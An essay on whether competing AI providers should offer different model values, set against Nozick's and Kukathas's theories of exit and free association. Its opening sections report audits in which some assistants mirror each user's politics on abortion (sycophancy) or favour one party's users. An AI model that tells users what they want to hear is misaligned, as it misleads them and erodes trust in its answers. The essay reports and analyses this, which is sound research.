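# A market of AI providers with different values: the case from Nozick and Kukathas, and its republican, egalitarian and democratic critics

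## Who sets the values of AI systems, and what market pluralism proposes

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions on which people disagree morally and politically. How they answer is mostly up to the provider, the company or other body that trains or offers a system and decides how it behaves by default. A system's model values are the priorities and judgements it shows in what it says, refuses and recommends. Market pluralism is the view that many competing providers should offer different model values and people should choose among them, with no government, majority or single company fixing these values for everyone. The view draws on two theories of a free society, Robert Nozick's framework for utopia and Chandran Kukathas's liberal archipelago, which both give great weight to the freedom to join and leave a community.

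When a user asks an AI assistant whether abortion is wrong, the assistant can argue for an answer, agree with whatever the user seems to think, lay out several positions, or decline. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda 2026) reports on 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers, on abortion and four other topics. Each scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, asked the question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. OpenAI's GPT took a position on abortion that matched each user's politics. Google's Gemma declined every time. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost nobody else, and it did not adopt their view when it answered. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, sided with conservatives and gave liberals centrist replies. All six systems agreed with the user on whether pineapple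 belongs on pizza, which shows that they were able to take sides and that, where they held back on abortion, they were following a policy, though not necessarily one that anybody wrote down.

Declining to take a position can itself favour one side. A reply from Claude in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gives reasonable disagreement about abortion as the reason for staying neutral. But somebody who thinks abortion is killing, or who thinks a ban plainly violates women's rights, may not accept that the other side is reasonable. Cruder refusals favour a side more openly. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had language models fill in a survey about abortion in the role of particular women. A small Llama model from Meta sometimes leaned against abortion, refusing on the ground that it could not produce content that "promotes or condones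 abortion", and at other times leaned the other way, refusing because the survey's options would stigmatise people who had had one.

Giving both sides does not avoid this difficulty, because somebody still has to decide which questions have two sides. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a test for the Washington Post, found that Gemini gave arguments for and against even on whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. No other model in the test offered an argument for conquest. Both approaches reflect a judgement about whether the question is open.

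Some defaults can still be less partisan than others. Schaul also describes an earlier study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, in which 10,000 Americans rated chatbots' answers for political slant and preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party. If that preference holds widely, a single careful default might satisfy most people on most questions, and the case for many providers would rest on the remaining people and questions.

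### How providers set model values

Values enter an AI system at several stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word across an enormous body of text chosen by the company. The resulting model is knowledgeable but not yet an assistant. Timoneda explains that if it is asked about the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer by training it on prompts paired with good responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to each prompt, typically four to nine, and human raters rank them from best to worst. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the company adjusts the assistant until it scores well by those predictions.

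Much of the moral content enters through the rankings. Raters apply the company's rules and their own judgement, and in writing those rules the company has to decide which political questions have a right answer and how to treat a user who holds the wrong one. Some of the results are unintended. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models learn to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. This may partly explain why GPT mirrors each user's views on abortion, but an outsider cannot tell, because developers disclose only part of the process.

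Some providers publish the rules for their models. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) sets out how the models behind the company's products are intended to behave. Its goals include being useful, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational damage, so the provider's own interests help shape the defaults. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a guide for training and evaluation inside the company and as something outsiders can criticise. Publication makes criticism easier but gives critics no power to change the rules.

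Much of an AI system's behavior can still be adjusted after training. The provider can add a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's first message), a classifier that blocks certain requests, or a filter that alters answers before they reach the user. Business customers who build products on a provider's model usually write their own system prompts, and many assistants let users set a tone or a standing preference.

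These settings can change the political slant of a model's answers even when they don't mention politics. The Post's test found that 80 percent of answers from OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments, but Schaul had instructed every model to write at most 30 words, at a ninth-grade level and without a title for "the essay". *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, got similar results with the same instructions. Without the word limit, the share of left-only answers from OpenAI's model fell to 62 percent, and without any system prompt it fell to 34 percent. Claude's share fell from 38 percent to 16.7 and then 9.3 percent. So a shop that wants short replies from its customer assistant may also get more one-sided ones, though neither the shop nor the provider chose that.

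The values can also change between releases. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. A user who had chosen the older release for the way it responded would have had to notice the change on their own.

### Provider, state or user

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks who has the right to choose the principles for AI when people hold competing moral views, and how to avoid some people imposing theirs on the rest. The provider, the state, or the user can make this decision.

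AI providers now hold most of the power to set their systems' values, and at least one is uneasy about that. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI says that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its *Model Spec*, and made some changes where they disagreed with it. This was consultation, because OpenAI designed the survey and made the final decisions.

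The clearest American example of state direction is Executive Order 14319, signed by Donald Trump on 23 July 2025 and published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, which makes the order partly a disclosure rule. The order also shows how hard neutrality is to legislate. The only ideology it names as a threat is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it says includes critical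 race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. A developer whose model treats systemic racism as an established finding could reasonably wonder whether the state is asking for neutrality or for the opposite view.

The order was still in force in the autumn of 2026, though agencies were applying it unevenly. On 20 October the Pentagon's head of contracting policy told acquisition officials that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, had set softer terms. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency dropped the ban on embedded "partisan or ideological judgments" from its standard clause after industry objected, and now requires "reasonable efforts" towards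 factual answers. The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and to suspend their use at any time.

The order covers only federal purchasing, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Under market pluralism, a government office may choose the values of the AI assistants it uses, as any customer may. But the federal government is a very large customer, and a provider that would rather train one model than two has a reason to offer the public the same model it trained for the government.

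The remaining option is to let users choose. Schaul quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2023 that the company would make the default as neutral as it could, but that the real solution was personalisation, because people mean different things by "neutral". However, the freedom to switch assistants does not help people affected by a system they never chose. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) points out that a system can serve one group's goals at the expense of another's, and that many of the people it affects neither built it nor use it. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, where the communities that bear the consequences have the least power to correct the model.

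### Variety within a model and variety between providers

Altman's remark describes a single model that adapts to many views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms of this pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable opinion, gives all the reasonable answers to a question. On abortion, it sets out the main positions. A steerably pluralistic model gives an answer that faithfully reflects a specified attribute, such as a religion or a school of thought, so it can answer as a Catholic moralist or as a defender of abortion rights. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. If six in ten members of that population think abortion permissible, the model gives that answer about six times in ten.

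Each of these approaches requires the designer to set limits by deciding which answers count as reasonable, which attributes users may select, or which population is the reference. Sorensen and colleagues concede that users should perhaps not be able to select some attributes, such as hate speech, and that drawing that line may be subjective or arbitrary. So a single provider, even with a very adaptable model, still sets the range within which everyone else chooses.

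Variety among providers spreads that decision across many groups. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, proposes something close to this idea out of concern about corporate power over public debate. Communities, professional bodies and governments would realign existing models to their own norms, using newer methods that avoid the expense of retraining from scratch. A coalition of doctors, for example, might offer a model that answers questions about vaccines from sources it trusts. Peter acknowledges that the original training data would still shape the answers, that companies may learn to make their models harder to realign, and that reaching a large public takes expensive infrastructure. Many of the new providers would therefore have to rent infrastructure from a few large ones.

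### What market pluralism claims, and who objects

Throughout this dispute, people use two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman, exit and voice. Exit means leaving a provider or community, whether or not one joins another. Voice means trying to change it from within by complaining, voting or bargaining.

Market pluralism would let any company, church, university or club offer an AI system with the values it prefers, within common rules against serious harm, and let each person use one, several or none. On this view, a society need not settle its disagreements about abortion, assisted dying, religion and the proper reach of the state before it has AI systems that speak about them. The proposal relies on people's ability to exit, that is, to leave a provider whose values they dislike, while a provider with unusual values can go on serving the few who share them. Gabriel instead looks for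 a single set of fair principles for everyone, which people of different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection. Nozick and Kukathas wrote about communities and states, so the strength of their arguments when applied to AI providers depends on how closely a provider resembles a community that people really can leave.

The critics are also liberals. They accept that people will go on disagreeing about how to live, and they want individuals to be free to follow their own views, but they deny that being able to leave a provider is enough to protect that freedom. Republicans, in the sense of an old philosophical tradition rather than the American party, define freedom as the absence of domination. They object that a provider able to change a system's values at will dominates its users even while it treats them well. Egalitarians object that people differ greatly in their power to bargain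 and to leave, so providers will attend to those who can leave and neglect the rest. Democratic critics hold that AI systems help set the terms on which a whole society lives, including for people who don't use them, and that the members of that society should decide those terms together as equals.

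## Nozick's framework for utopia

The older of the two theories behind market pluralism comes from the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The book defends a minimal state, which does nothing more than protect people's rights to life, liberty, property and contract. Nozick argues that only such a state is legitimate, but he worries that it would not inspire anyone. He answers that it could, because people with different ideas of a good life would be free to build, join and leave their own communities.

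Nozick deliberately leaves his moral arguments for individual liberty out of this chapter, so that readers who reject his theory of rights, as many do, still have to answer the chapter's argument. He never replied to his critics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, and some steps of the argument remained imprecise. In *The framework for utopia*, Bader reconstructs those steps and concludes that they establish less than Nozick hoped.

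### Imagined worlds

A utopia is supposed to be the best of all possible worlds, and Nozick asks for whom. The world one person would most like to live in won't be exactly the one her neighbour would choose, yet a utopia has to be the best for both. Nozick uses a thought experiment to explore what such a world could be like.

In Nozick's thought experiment, you can imagine any world, with any people in it, and it comes into existence with you inside. Everyone else there can stay or imagine another world and move to it, and the people they imagine can do the same. If some people leave your world, it continues without them, and you may then decide to leave too. This goes on until, perhaps, there are some worlds that nobody wants to leave.

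Nozick calls a world an association if everybody in it is free to move to any other world they can imagine. A world that stops some of its people from leaving is an "east-berlin". An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another that they would rather join and believe would last. Almost anyone can imagine a world in which a thousand gifted people devote themselves to his comfort, but this doesn't make his present association unstable, because he can't believe that they would stay.

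The definition of a stable association is circular, because it refers to associations that would last, and those are themselves stable associations. Nozick knows this but doesn't pursue it. Bader thinks the circularity is harmless, because one can test whether an association is stable by checking the rivals its members would prefer, then the rivals to those rivals, and so on. In some cases, though, the checking never ends.

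Stability rules out exploitation. Suppose you imagine a kingdom in which you rule absolutely and live off everybody else's work. Your subjects would do better in the same kingdom without you, so they imagine that one and leave. The same would happen if there were two exploiters, or twenty. In general, an association is stable only if it contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off on their own. Economists have a closely related idea, the core of a game, which is the set of divisions of goods under which no group of players could make all its members better off by withdrawing and dealing only with one another. Nozick warns that theorems about the core don't carry over directly, because his model is more complicated than the ones economists have studied.

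Someone imagining a world could ensure that nobody leaves it by filling it with slaves who want nothing more than to be slaves there. Nozick therefore forbids describing the inhabitants so that their wanting to live there follows, either logically or through causes the imaginer knows about. Bader suggests the simpler rule of generating the inhabitants at random. Neither rule has a counterpart in real life, where communities shape what their members want.

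The model so far doesn't determine how many stable worlds there will be. Nozick expects many, because people are so different. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Frank Sinatra, Buddha, Henry Ford, Emma Goldman and some thirty others, adds "you, and your parents", and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. His view is compatible with objective values. There may be an objectively best life for each person, as long as these lives differ too much for one kind of community to serve them all. Or several very different lives may tie for best.

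Bader explains more exactly why different people may need different utopias. A world is best only by somebody's standards, so two people who disagree about which world is best can't both live in their best world if they share one. Even people with the same values may need separate communities if they weigh them differently, for example if one would give up a lot of privacy for a little more company and the other wouldn't. Members of a community need to agree only on which institutions are best. They can rank all the others differently, and they can disagree about food, music and religion if those don't affect the rules they want to live under. Bader also points out that variety has no value of its own in this argument. If everyone wanted the same thing, a single community would do, and if people's wishes changed, the best communities would change with them.

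### What a community will give for a member

In Nozick's model, people choose communities and communities also choose people. An association will admit a newcomer only if its members gain at least as much from her presence as they give up. Nozick distinguishes between what she takes, which is the value the other members place on whatever they give her, and what she gets, which is the value she places on membership. Only what she takes limits what they will offer her.

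Nozick concludes that in a stable association every member receives her marginal contribution, the amount by which the association's total rises when she joins. Suppose that a carpenter would add 10 units to any of a large number of associations. If one offers her 4, another will gain by offering 6, and the bids will rise until she is offered 10 or nearly 10. No association will offer more than 10, because it would lose by admitting her. The associations can't agree to limit what she receives, because she can always imagine another one outside the agreement. This is the economists' model of a competitive labour market, in which firms bid for a worker until she receives her marginal contribution.

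If only one association is left to bid for the carpenter, she still adds 10 units, but the association only has to offer her more than she could make alone. If she can make 2 units by herself, an offer of slightly more than 2 is enough, and the other members keep nearly 8. Nozick doesn't work through this case, because his imaginary world always has other bidders, but it follows from the same reasoning. Workers in a town with a single large employer are in a similar position.

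Another person might add only 0.1 units to any association he joined, perhaps because he is old or ill. Even if a thousand associations compete for him, none will give up more than 0.1 units to have him. If looking after him would take more from the others than he adds, none will admit him. So competition stops communities from giving people less than they contribute, but it doesn't help people who have little to contribute.

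Nozick's framework does allow an association to support members who contribute little. The others can give away part of what they receive, or all the members can agree to another rule, such as equal shares. Suppose that nine people who each add 10 units live with the man who adds 0.1. Their total is 90.1, so an equal share is 9.01 and each of the nine gives up 0.99. The association can last as long as all nine believe in equal shares, but if one of them stops believing in the rule, she can get 10 from another association. The man may also gain far more from membership than he takes from the others, because he may value their company enormously while his presence takes almost nothing from them.

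Nozick also hasn't shown that any stable association exists, a gap he mentions in a parenthesis. Suppose a community of *n* people produces *n*² units and divides them equally. Ten people produce 100 units and get 10 each, while twenty produce 400 and get 20 each. Everybody does better in a bigger community, so people keep moving to bigger ones and no size is stable.

The community also can't give every member her marginal contribution. The tenth member raises the total from 81 to 100, so her marginal contribution is 19. The same is true of each of the other nine, so giving all ten their marginal contributions would take 190 units, and the community has only 100. The bidding argument is therefore weakest where a community becomes more valuable to each member as it grows.

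### From imagined worlds to real communities

Nozick says the real-life counterpart of the model is a society with a wide range of communities, which people can enter if the members accept them, leave if they wish, and shape as they like. The framework is the set of common rules under which these communities coexist. He calls the result a meta-utopia, a place for trying out utopias. Under Bader's exact definition, a framework is a meta-utopia if and only if the members of every association in it consider their own association the best available.

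Nozick lists several ways real life falls short of the model. People can't create the neighbours they want, so someone whose ideal community needs two hundred like-minded people may find only twelve. Communities affect one another and need some way to defend themselves and settle disputes. It takes time and money to find out about other communities and move to them. Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they don't leave.

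Because of these differences, members who stay in an association are not necessarily satisfied with it. Suppose the carpenter's association gives her 6 units, another would give her 10, and she would lose 5 by moving. She stays, because moving would leave her with 5. Her association could cut her share to just over 5 and she would still stay. To an outsider, the association would look stable. Bader therefore says that stability proves an association is utopian only when nobody is coercing the members and they would lose nothing by moving.

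Nozick accepts that the real framework is a "pale projection" of the model. He also accepts that coming close to an ideal can sometimes be worse than staying well away from it, so it might be better to break some of the model's conditions deliberately to compensate for others that nobody can meet. He argues that more people can get close to the life they want when the framework offers many kinds of community than when there is only one, but he acknowledges that he has not proved this.

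The communities can be as strict as they like. Nozick mentions limits on which books may circulate and on sexual behaviour, and he thinks it possible that no community under his libertarian framework would choose to be libertarian. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) cites the Amish, who live without electricity. Outsiders may think this makes Amish lives worse, but nobody has grounds to forbid it so long as the Amish don't hold anyone captive.

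A community may also refuse to let members opt out of its rules while staying. Nozick thinks a kibbutz can require everyone to share equally but a nation can't, because people in a small community can't avoid those who break with its way of life, while citizens of a nation mostly only know that such people exist. He then considers a country where nearly everybody wants to live in a communist community, so that no other kind can survive and the one person who objects has to conform. Nozick regrets this, but holds that nobody has violated the objector's rights, because he has no right to others' help in living differently, so his freedom to leave does not entitle him to another kind of community to join.

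Nozick is less comfortable with communities that change their rules after people have joined. He remarks that "If you don't like it here, don't join" has more force than telling someone to leave. When a community changes its rules, a member who has spent half her life there, with friends and a house, is in much the same position as a citizen whose country changes its laws. Nozick first suggests that the wider society could require communities to compensate members who object to a change. He then decides that this is unnecessary, because people can write the same protection into their contracts when they join, and use the money to leave. That works for someone who foresaw the change, or knew to ask for a general clause, and who had enough bargaining power to get it, which the carpenter with one bidder probably wouldn't have.

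### Designing one society or filtering many

Nozick disagrees with the common view that there is one best kind of society, but he argues that even people who hold it should want the framework, as a way of finding out what that society is like.

One way to look for the best society would be to design it. A few clever people would work out what it is, and everyone would then follow their plan. Nozick asks the reader to imagine cavemen doing this for all time to come, and to consider whether we are much better placed than they were. People and their relations with one another are so complicated that even a genius could not be confident of how a designed society would turn out.

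The alternative to designing a utopia is to filter, starting with many candidate communities and rejecting those that go wrong. This takes less knowledge, because it is easier to recognise a fault in an existing community than to describe a faultless one in advance. Under the framework, people do the filtering themselves by trying out communities and leaving or changing the ones they don't like. Monks, communists and crackpots may all still design communities and invite others to join, but each community has to attract and keep its own members. As the surviving communities improve, people become harder to please, which improves the filter, and founders have better examples to copy, which improves the candidates. A type of community that failed once can also be tried again when conditions change, whereas a mutation lost in evolution is harder to recover.

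Nozick admits that other filters are possible, so the argument does not favour his framework alone. The argument also depends on people leaving bad communities and staying in good ones. If the carpenter stays because moving is expensive, the filter has let through a community that she thinks is second-rate.

A further limit appears in a footnote about genetic engineering. Nozick complains that biologists tend to ask which types of person they should produce. They could instead run a "genetic supermarket" that meets individual parents' wishes within certain moral limits, so that no central decision fixes what future people are like. He then notices that the parents' separate choices might upset the ratio of boys to girls. A government could make clinics pair each couple who want a boy with a couple who want a girl, but he thinks keeping the ratio would be harder in a purely libertarian system.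 Parents may each be happy with their own choice and still dislike the resulting ratio, which they can't escape by going to a different clinic.

### Whose preferences count

Nozick thinks the framework's appeal to people who already have a utopia in mind depends on what they are prepared to do to others. Existentialist utopians want their kind of community to exist for those who wish to live in it, so they can support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionary utopians want everybody to live in their kind of community, but will only use persuasion. They can support the framework too, since they want willing converts, though they see no particular merit in the other communities it allows. Imperialist utopians are willing to use force, and will oppose the framework for as long as anyone disagrees with them.

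Philosophical Disquisitions' *What is Utopia?* (2016) takes this to mean that the framework cannot accommodate imperialist communities, and is therefore less neutral than it first seemed. Bader rejects this reading, which he has also found in other critics. He argues that the framework rules out only imperialist behaviour. A sect that thinks the whole world should obey its law may set up a community and live by that law, and its members may believe that theirs is the best community there is, but they may not impose their law on other communities by force.

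Bader argues that the sect's wishes about its own life should count but its wishes about the next valley shouldn't, because a utopia has to be the best world for each person in it and so can include only wishes that can all come true together. If the sect wants to live under religious law and its neighbours want to live without it, both can have what they want in separate communities. But if the sect also wants the neighbours to live under the law, one side has to lose. Preferences about one's own association can in principle all be satisfied at once, whatever they are, but this no longer holds when preferences about other people's associations are included. Bader leaves out preferences about the framework itself for the same reason, so the framework is the one arrangement that people don't get to choose, and the democratic critics will object to that.

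Bader's test is logically hard to fault, but it leaves out much of what people disagree about. Someone who thinks that abortion is killing mainly wants abortions to stop, not just to live in a community without them. Someone who thinks that a strict sect is ruining its daughters' lives will still object even if his own daughters live elsewhere. The test sets these wishes aside, however serious they are, because they conflict with other people's. A society could be a complete meta-utopia by this definition even if half its members believed that something terrible was happening in a neighboring community.

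### Three arguments for the minimal state

Nozick ends the chapter by declaring that the framework is equivalent to the minimal state. Bader finds three separate arguments for the minimal state in the preceding discussion and thinks none of them is enough.

Nozick's stated aim was to show that the minimal state is inspiring. Bader replies that the communities inside it are what inspire people, and that each mainly inspires its own members. Someone who values variety, or likes the thought of everyone living as they choose, may well find the whole arrangement inspiring too, but Nozick gives no reason to anyone who cares for neither. Many larger states also leave people free to experiment with ways of living, so even if the framework does inspire, it doesn't follow that the state should be minimal. Nozick's argument is still an answer to the complaint that the minimal state is a dreary ideal.

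Bader has a higher opinion of the argument that the minimal state is common ground. A larger state restricts what communities can be like. Even if a restriction is mild, somebody might want to live in a community that breaks it, and she then can't have the association she thinks best. Only a state that does no more than keep communities from coercing people is compatible with every possible set of preferences about one's own association. If everyone did live in their ideal community, a larger state would have no use for its extra powers, since nobody would want to belong to a community that broke its rules. So everybody should be able to accept the minimal state as suitable for a utopia, even those who think we are nowhere near ready for one.

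But this gives only an upper limit on the state and doesn't show that there should be one at all. It also gives no account of who owns what, although property is central to the minimal state of Nozick's earlier chapters. More seriously, it doesn't forbid killing. An association is stable if nobody in it would rather be elsewhere, so killing everyone who would rather be elsewhere makes it stable. An association whose members were forced in or brainwashed could also meet the definition, which depends only on what the current members prefer, however they came to prefer it. To exclude these cases, Nozick needs the theory of rights that he left out. The argument also won't persuade people who think that a good society has to meet some objective standard, whatever its members prefer.

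The last argument is that the minimal state is the best means of getting close to utopia. This is an empirical claim, and Bader describes four ways in which people can end up in a community that is stable but not the best in their own eyes. Transaction costs can keep them from moving, as with the carpenter. Coordination can fail, as when fifty families would all rather live in a new settlement by the river but none of them will go first. People can have false beliefs, for instance that a community they would prefer is about to collapse. And some people, through weakness of will, never get round to leaving for a community they think is better.

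These cases need not violate anyone's rights, so a minimal state would do nothing about them. A larger state might, for example, help people with the cost of moving, but Nozick would not allow even compulsory information programmes or waiting periods for people who want to join a new community. Bader doesn't say that the larger state would do better. That depends on how common such traps are, how bad they are, and what it would cost to remove them, none of which philosophy can settle.

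Bader adds that the aim of getting as close as possible to utopia can justify things that Nozick would reject. Suppose that a community of two hundred can't survive without its only doctor, and that the doctor wants to leave. Forcing her to stay would give two hundred people the association they think best and deny one person hers. Someone who cares only about the total seems to have no reason to let her go. He concludes that the chapter is best read as extra support for a minimal state that Nozick has already defended on other grounds. Someone who admires the framework but doesn't accept those other grounds therefore still has to work out how much a government should do to help people leave.

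### The right to leave

Nozick gives a central authority the job of stopping communities from invading one another, settling their disputes, and enforcing each person's right to leave. He recognizes that enforcing the right to leave is difficult. A community may have paid for someone's education on the understanding that he would use his skills there. Others may want to leave their families, or may have committed crimes for which they haven't been punished. Children ought to learn what other ways of life there are, but their parents may think it important that they not hear about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. Nozick says the principles for handling such cases will be complicated, and he doesn't supply them.

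Bader shows that Nozick's book leads to two different answers about when people may leave a community. If the doctor signed a contract to stay for ten years and wants to go after three, the community may hold her to it under Nozick's theory of rights. This would not count as coercion, because she gave up her right to leave when she signed. Nozick even says that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. But his utopia argument requires that she be able to go whatever she signed, because everyone in a meta-utopia must be in the association they now think best. The freedom to leave is therefore much wider in the last chapter than in Nozick's theory of contract. Bader notes that some burden on leaving is acceptable, but not one that keeps people in a community they no longer think best.

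Both versions have drawbacks. Few communities will pay for a member's training if anyone may leave at any time and owe nothing. If contracts set the terms of leaving, a community with enough bargaining power can make leaving ruinous and defend those terms by saying that everyone agreed to them.

Somebody also has to enforce whichever version people adopt. Kukathas (2012), in *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia*, denies that Nozick's framework is the same as the minimal state. Mark Friedman summarises Kukathas's reasons in Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*. A state has to collect taxes, which might destroy communities that produce little surplus. If it guarantees a right of exit, its officials must decide how easy leaving should be, and they may get this wrong. Kukathas also thinks the state will eventually reshape society in its own interests,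 so a utopia of Nozick's kind is possible only without a state.

Friedman answers that Nozick was describing an ideal state, not one that has existed. Nozick defends that state on the ground that peaceful people would arrive at it by voluntary steps, not on the ground that it has practical advantages over anarchy. This fairly describes the first part of the book, but the last chapter was meant to stand without that part, and even an ideal state would have to decide what to do about the doctor.

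## Kukathas on free association and toleration

Kukathas doubts that anyone should have the power to decide the doctor's case for every community. He had worked towards this view for two decades before he wrote about Nozick. *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992) is an early statement of it, and *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) is the fullest. Political philosophers usually ask what a government ought to do, but Kukathas, as Fagan explains in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights*, asks who ought to have authority. He answers that many separate bodies should, with none above the rest.

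Kukathas had already described the archipelago of the book's title in a paper that appeared in Portuguese as *O arquipélago liberal* (1998). He imagines a sea with many islands, where most islanders live by accident of circumstance. Some islands are lush, others are at risk of flooding, and nearly all have their own authority. Anyone may sail away. Sailors follow certain conventions, and a few powers deal with pirates, but nobody rules the whole archipelago. Kukathas thinks the world's states already live roughly like this, since liberal and despotic governments tolerate one another without a common superior. He admits in a footnote that the comparison is awkward for him because many states strictly limit who may enter.

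### From conscience to exit

Kukathas's theory starts from the claim that conscience is the most important human motive. He means that conscience is "what we think should guide us" (quoted in Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience*, 2005), not that it always prevails. People suffer when they act against their conscience, and some would rather die than do so. He concludes that nobody should force another person to do what she believes is wrong, even when her conscience is mistaken.

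Mises Review describes the theory as vulnerable here. Thomas Aquinas held that someone who follows a mistaken conscience may still do wrong if she could have known better. If so, it is unclear why others must always respect her choice. Kukathas can answer that no authority has perfect access to the truth either, so an authority with the power to overrule mistaken consciences will also overrule some correct ones. That is a reason to be slow to use force, but it does not establish his conclusion that consciences must be left alone even when they are plainly wrong.

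Few people can follow their conscience entirely alone. Someone who believes that property should be held in common needs other people to hold it with. Kukathas therefore wants people to be free to form groups, set the rules and enforce them on members. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, points out that freedom of association matters even to people who have no interest in freedom, because joining others lets them live by beliefs they may never have chosen.

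The freedom to associate includes the freedom to leave. For Kukathas, an authority is legitimate because its members acquiesce in it, whether or not its rules are just. A member who can no longer do so in good conscience may place herself under another authority or help to found a new one. The 1998 paper requires that some other association be willing to take her, and that the law of the wider society not recognise any power of her old one to keep her.

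Suppose a few members of a strict church reject one of its doctrines. Making them recant would violate their consciences, but legally forcing the church to keep them as dissenting members would violate the other members' consciences, which Kukathas considers just as illiberal. He thinks the two sides should part. He offers no general rule about who keeps the building, because in his view a theory of fundamental rights can't settle the terms of a separation between sides that disagree about those rights.

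This is why Kukathas wants no common view of justice for all communities. He puts toleration before justice, whereas the liberal philosopher John Rawls would tolerate moral views only as far as a just system of liberty has room for them. For Kukathas, a society is liberal to the extent that it tolerates dissent, and it can be liberal even if every group within it is intolerant, provided that dissenters may leave. This toleration requires little more than indifference, and people may despise those they tolerate. Kukathas does not value diversity for its own sake. He says that an orchestra of trombones would sound terrible, but that nobody wants a church whose members belong to different religions. He regards diversity as a fact of life and as the source of the conflicts that liberalism exists to handle.

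### No special rights and no required liberties

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, Kukathas's main opponent, argues that people need a culture to have meaningful choices, so the state may have to help minority cultures survive. But he values culture because it supports autonomy, the ability to examine one's aims and change them. On his view, therefore, a group that keeps its girls out of school loses its claim to be left alone.

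Levey (2004), reviewing *The Liberal Archipelago*, writes that Kukathas denies there is any warrant for cultural rights but gives communities great authority to live as they please. In Kukathas's view, only individuals have rights, so a community gets no subsidy, veto or reserved seat on account of its culture. His example of the Ngarrindjeri, an Aboriginal people of South Australia, suggests why. They were bitterly divided over whether certain religious beliefs attributed to them were authentic, and over whether to keep to those beliefs or move closer to the rest of Australian society. If the state had given a right to their culture, it would have had to pick a side.

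Kukathas does not require a community to give its members freedom of speech, equality or a broad education. His case depends on the view that an unexamined life can be a good one. He describes a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his district but has friends, a family, a skill he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. The fisherman may have more interest in protecting his view of the world than in questioning it. Another of his examples is Fatima, a wife and mother in a village who has accepted that role. Nobody forbids her to leave. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, report that Kukathas calls her free even if she has no idea that she could live elsewhere, because she has not rejected the life she has.

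In the 1992 article, Kukathas ruled out slavery and physical coercion. Ten years later he conceded that his liberal order could still contain female genital mutilation, ritual scarring and the physical oppression of women, and that it would leave many children at the mercy of their groups. It is hard to see how that oppression could continue under a ban on physical coercion unless nobody has the job of enforcing it.

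### Why he distrusts a correcting centre

He accepts these consequences because he thinks the remedy would be worse. *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (Kukathas 2009) develops an argument from an earlier lecture (Kukathas 2001) by comparing two imaginary societies. Both hold that people own themselves and that nobody may start a fight. They differ over what to do about communities that reject these principles.

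The Federation of Liberty leaves such communities alone unless they attack others. No group has a right to keep its members, and if one of them escapes, nobody has to send her back. But outsiders may not go in and fetch a member who is still there. They may broadcast to members that they could live differently, but they can't insist that the community stop jamming the signal. A captive may appoint an agent to free her, but an agent who merely suspects that there are captives may not force his way in to look. Kukathas admits that a Federation might contain no community that values liberty, and that even slavery might have a lawful place in it.

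The Union of Liberty enforces liberty everywhere. People may live under harsh rules, but only if they have agreed to them. Kukathas thinks this would close some religious communities, such as the Hutterites, who hold their property in common, unless every member had accepted the terms. It would also call much ordinary child-rearing into question, since parents restrict their children without consent. More importantly, somebody has to decide what counts as liberty and who may step in to protect it. If each community decided for itself, the Union would turn back into the Federation, so one court must have the final word. Kukathas expects the most powerful groups to capture that court. In the 2003 book he makes a similar point about liberal states in general. "Might always comes clothed in the philosophy of right," he writes, and he thinks the limits of these states' toleration reflect the balance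 of power more than any principle.

*Two Constructions* offers the United States as a warning. Its constitution was the most libertarian the world had known, yet it allowed slavery. The Union's most notable defender, evidently Abraham Lincoln, would have kept slavery to save the Union. But the example also counts against Kukathas, because a central government eventually abolished slavery by force in states that would have kept it. His objection to any final court of appeal is a better argument, because people can flee one cruel island for another, while people under a cruel central power may have nowhere to go.

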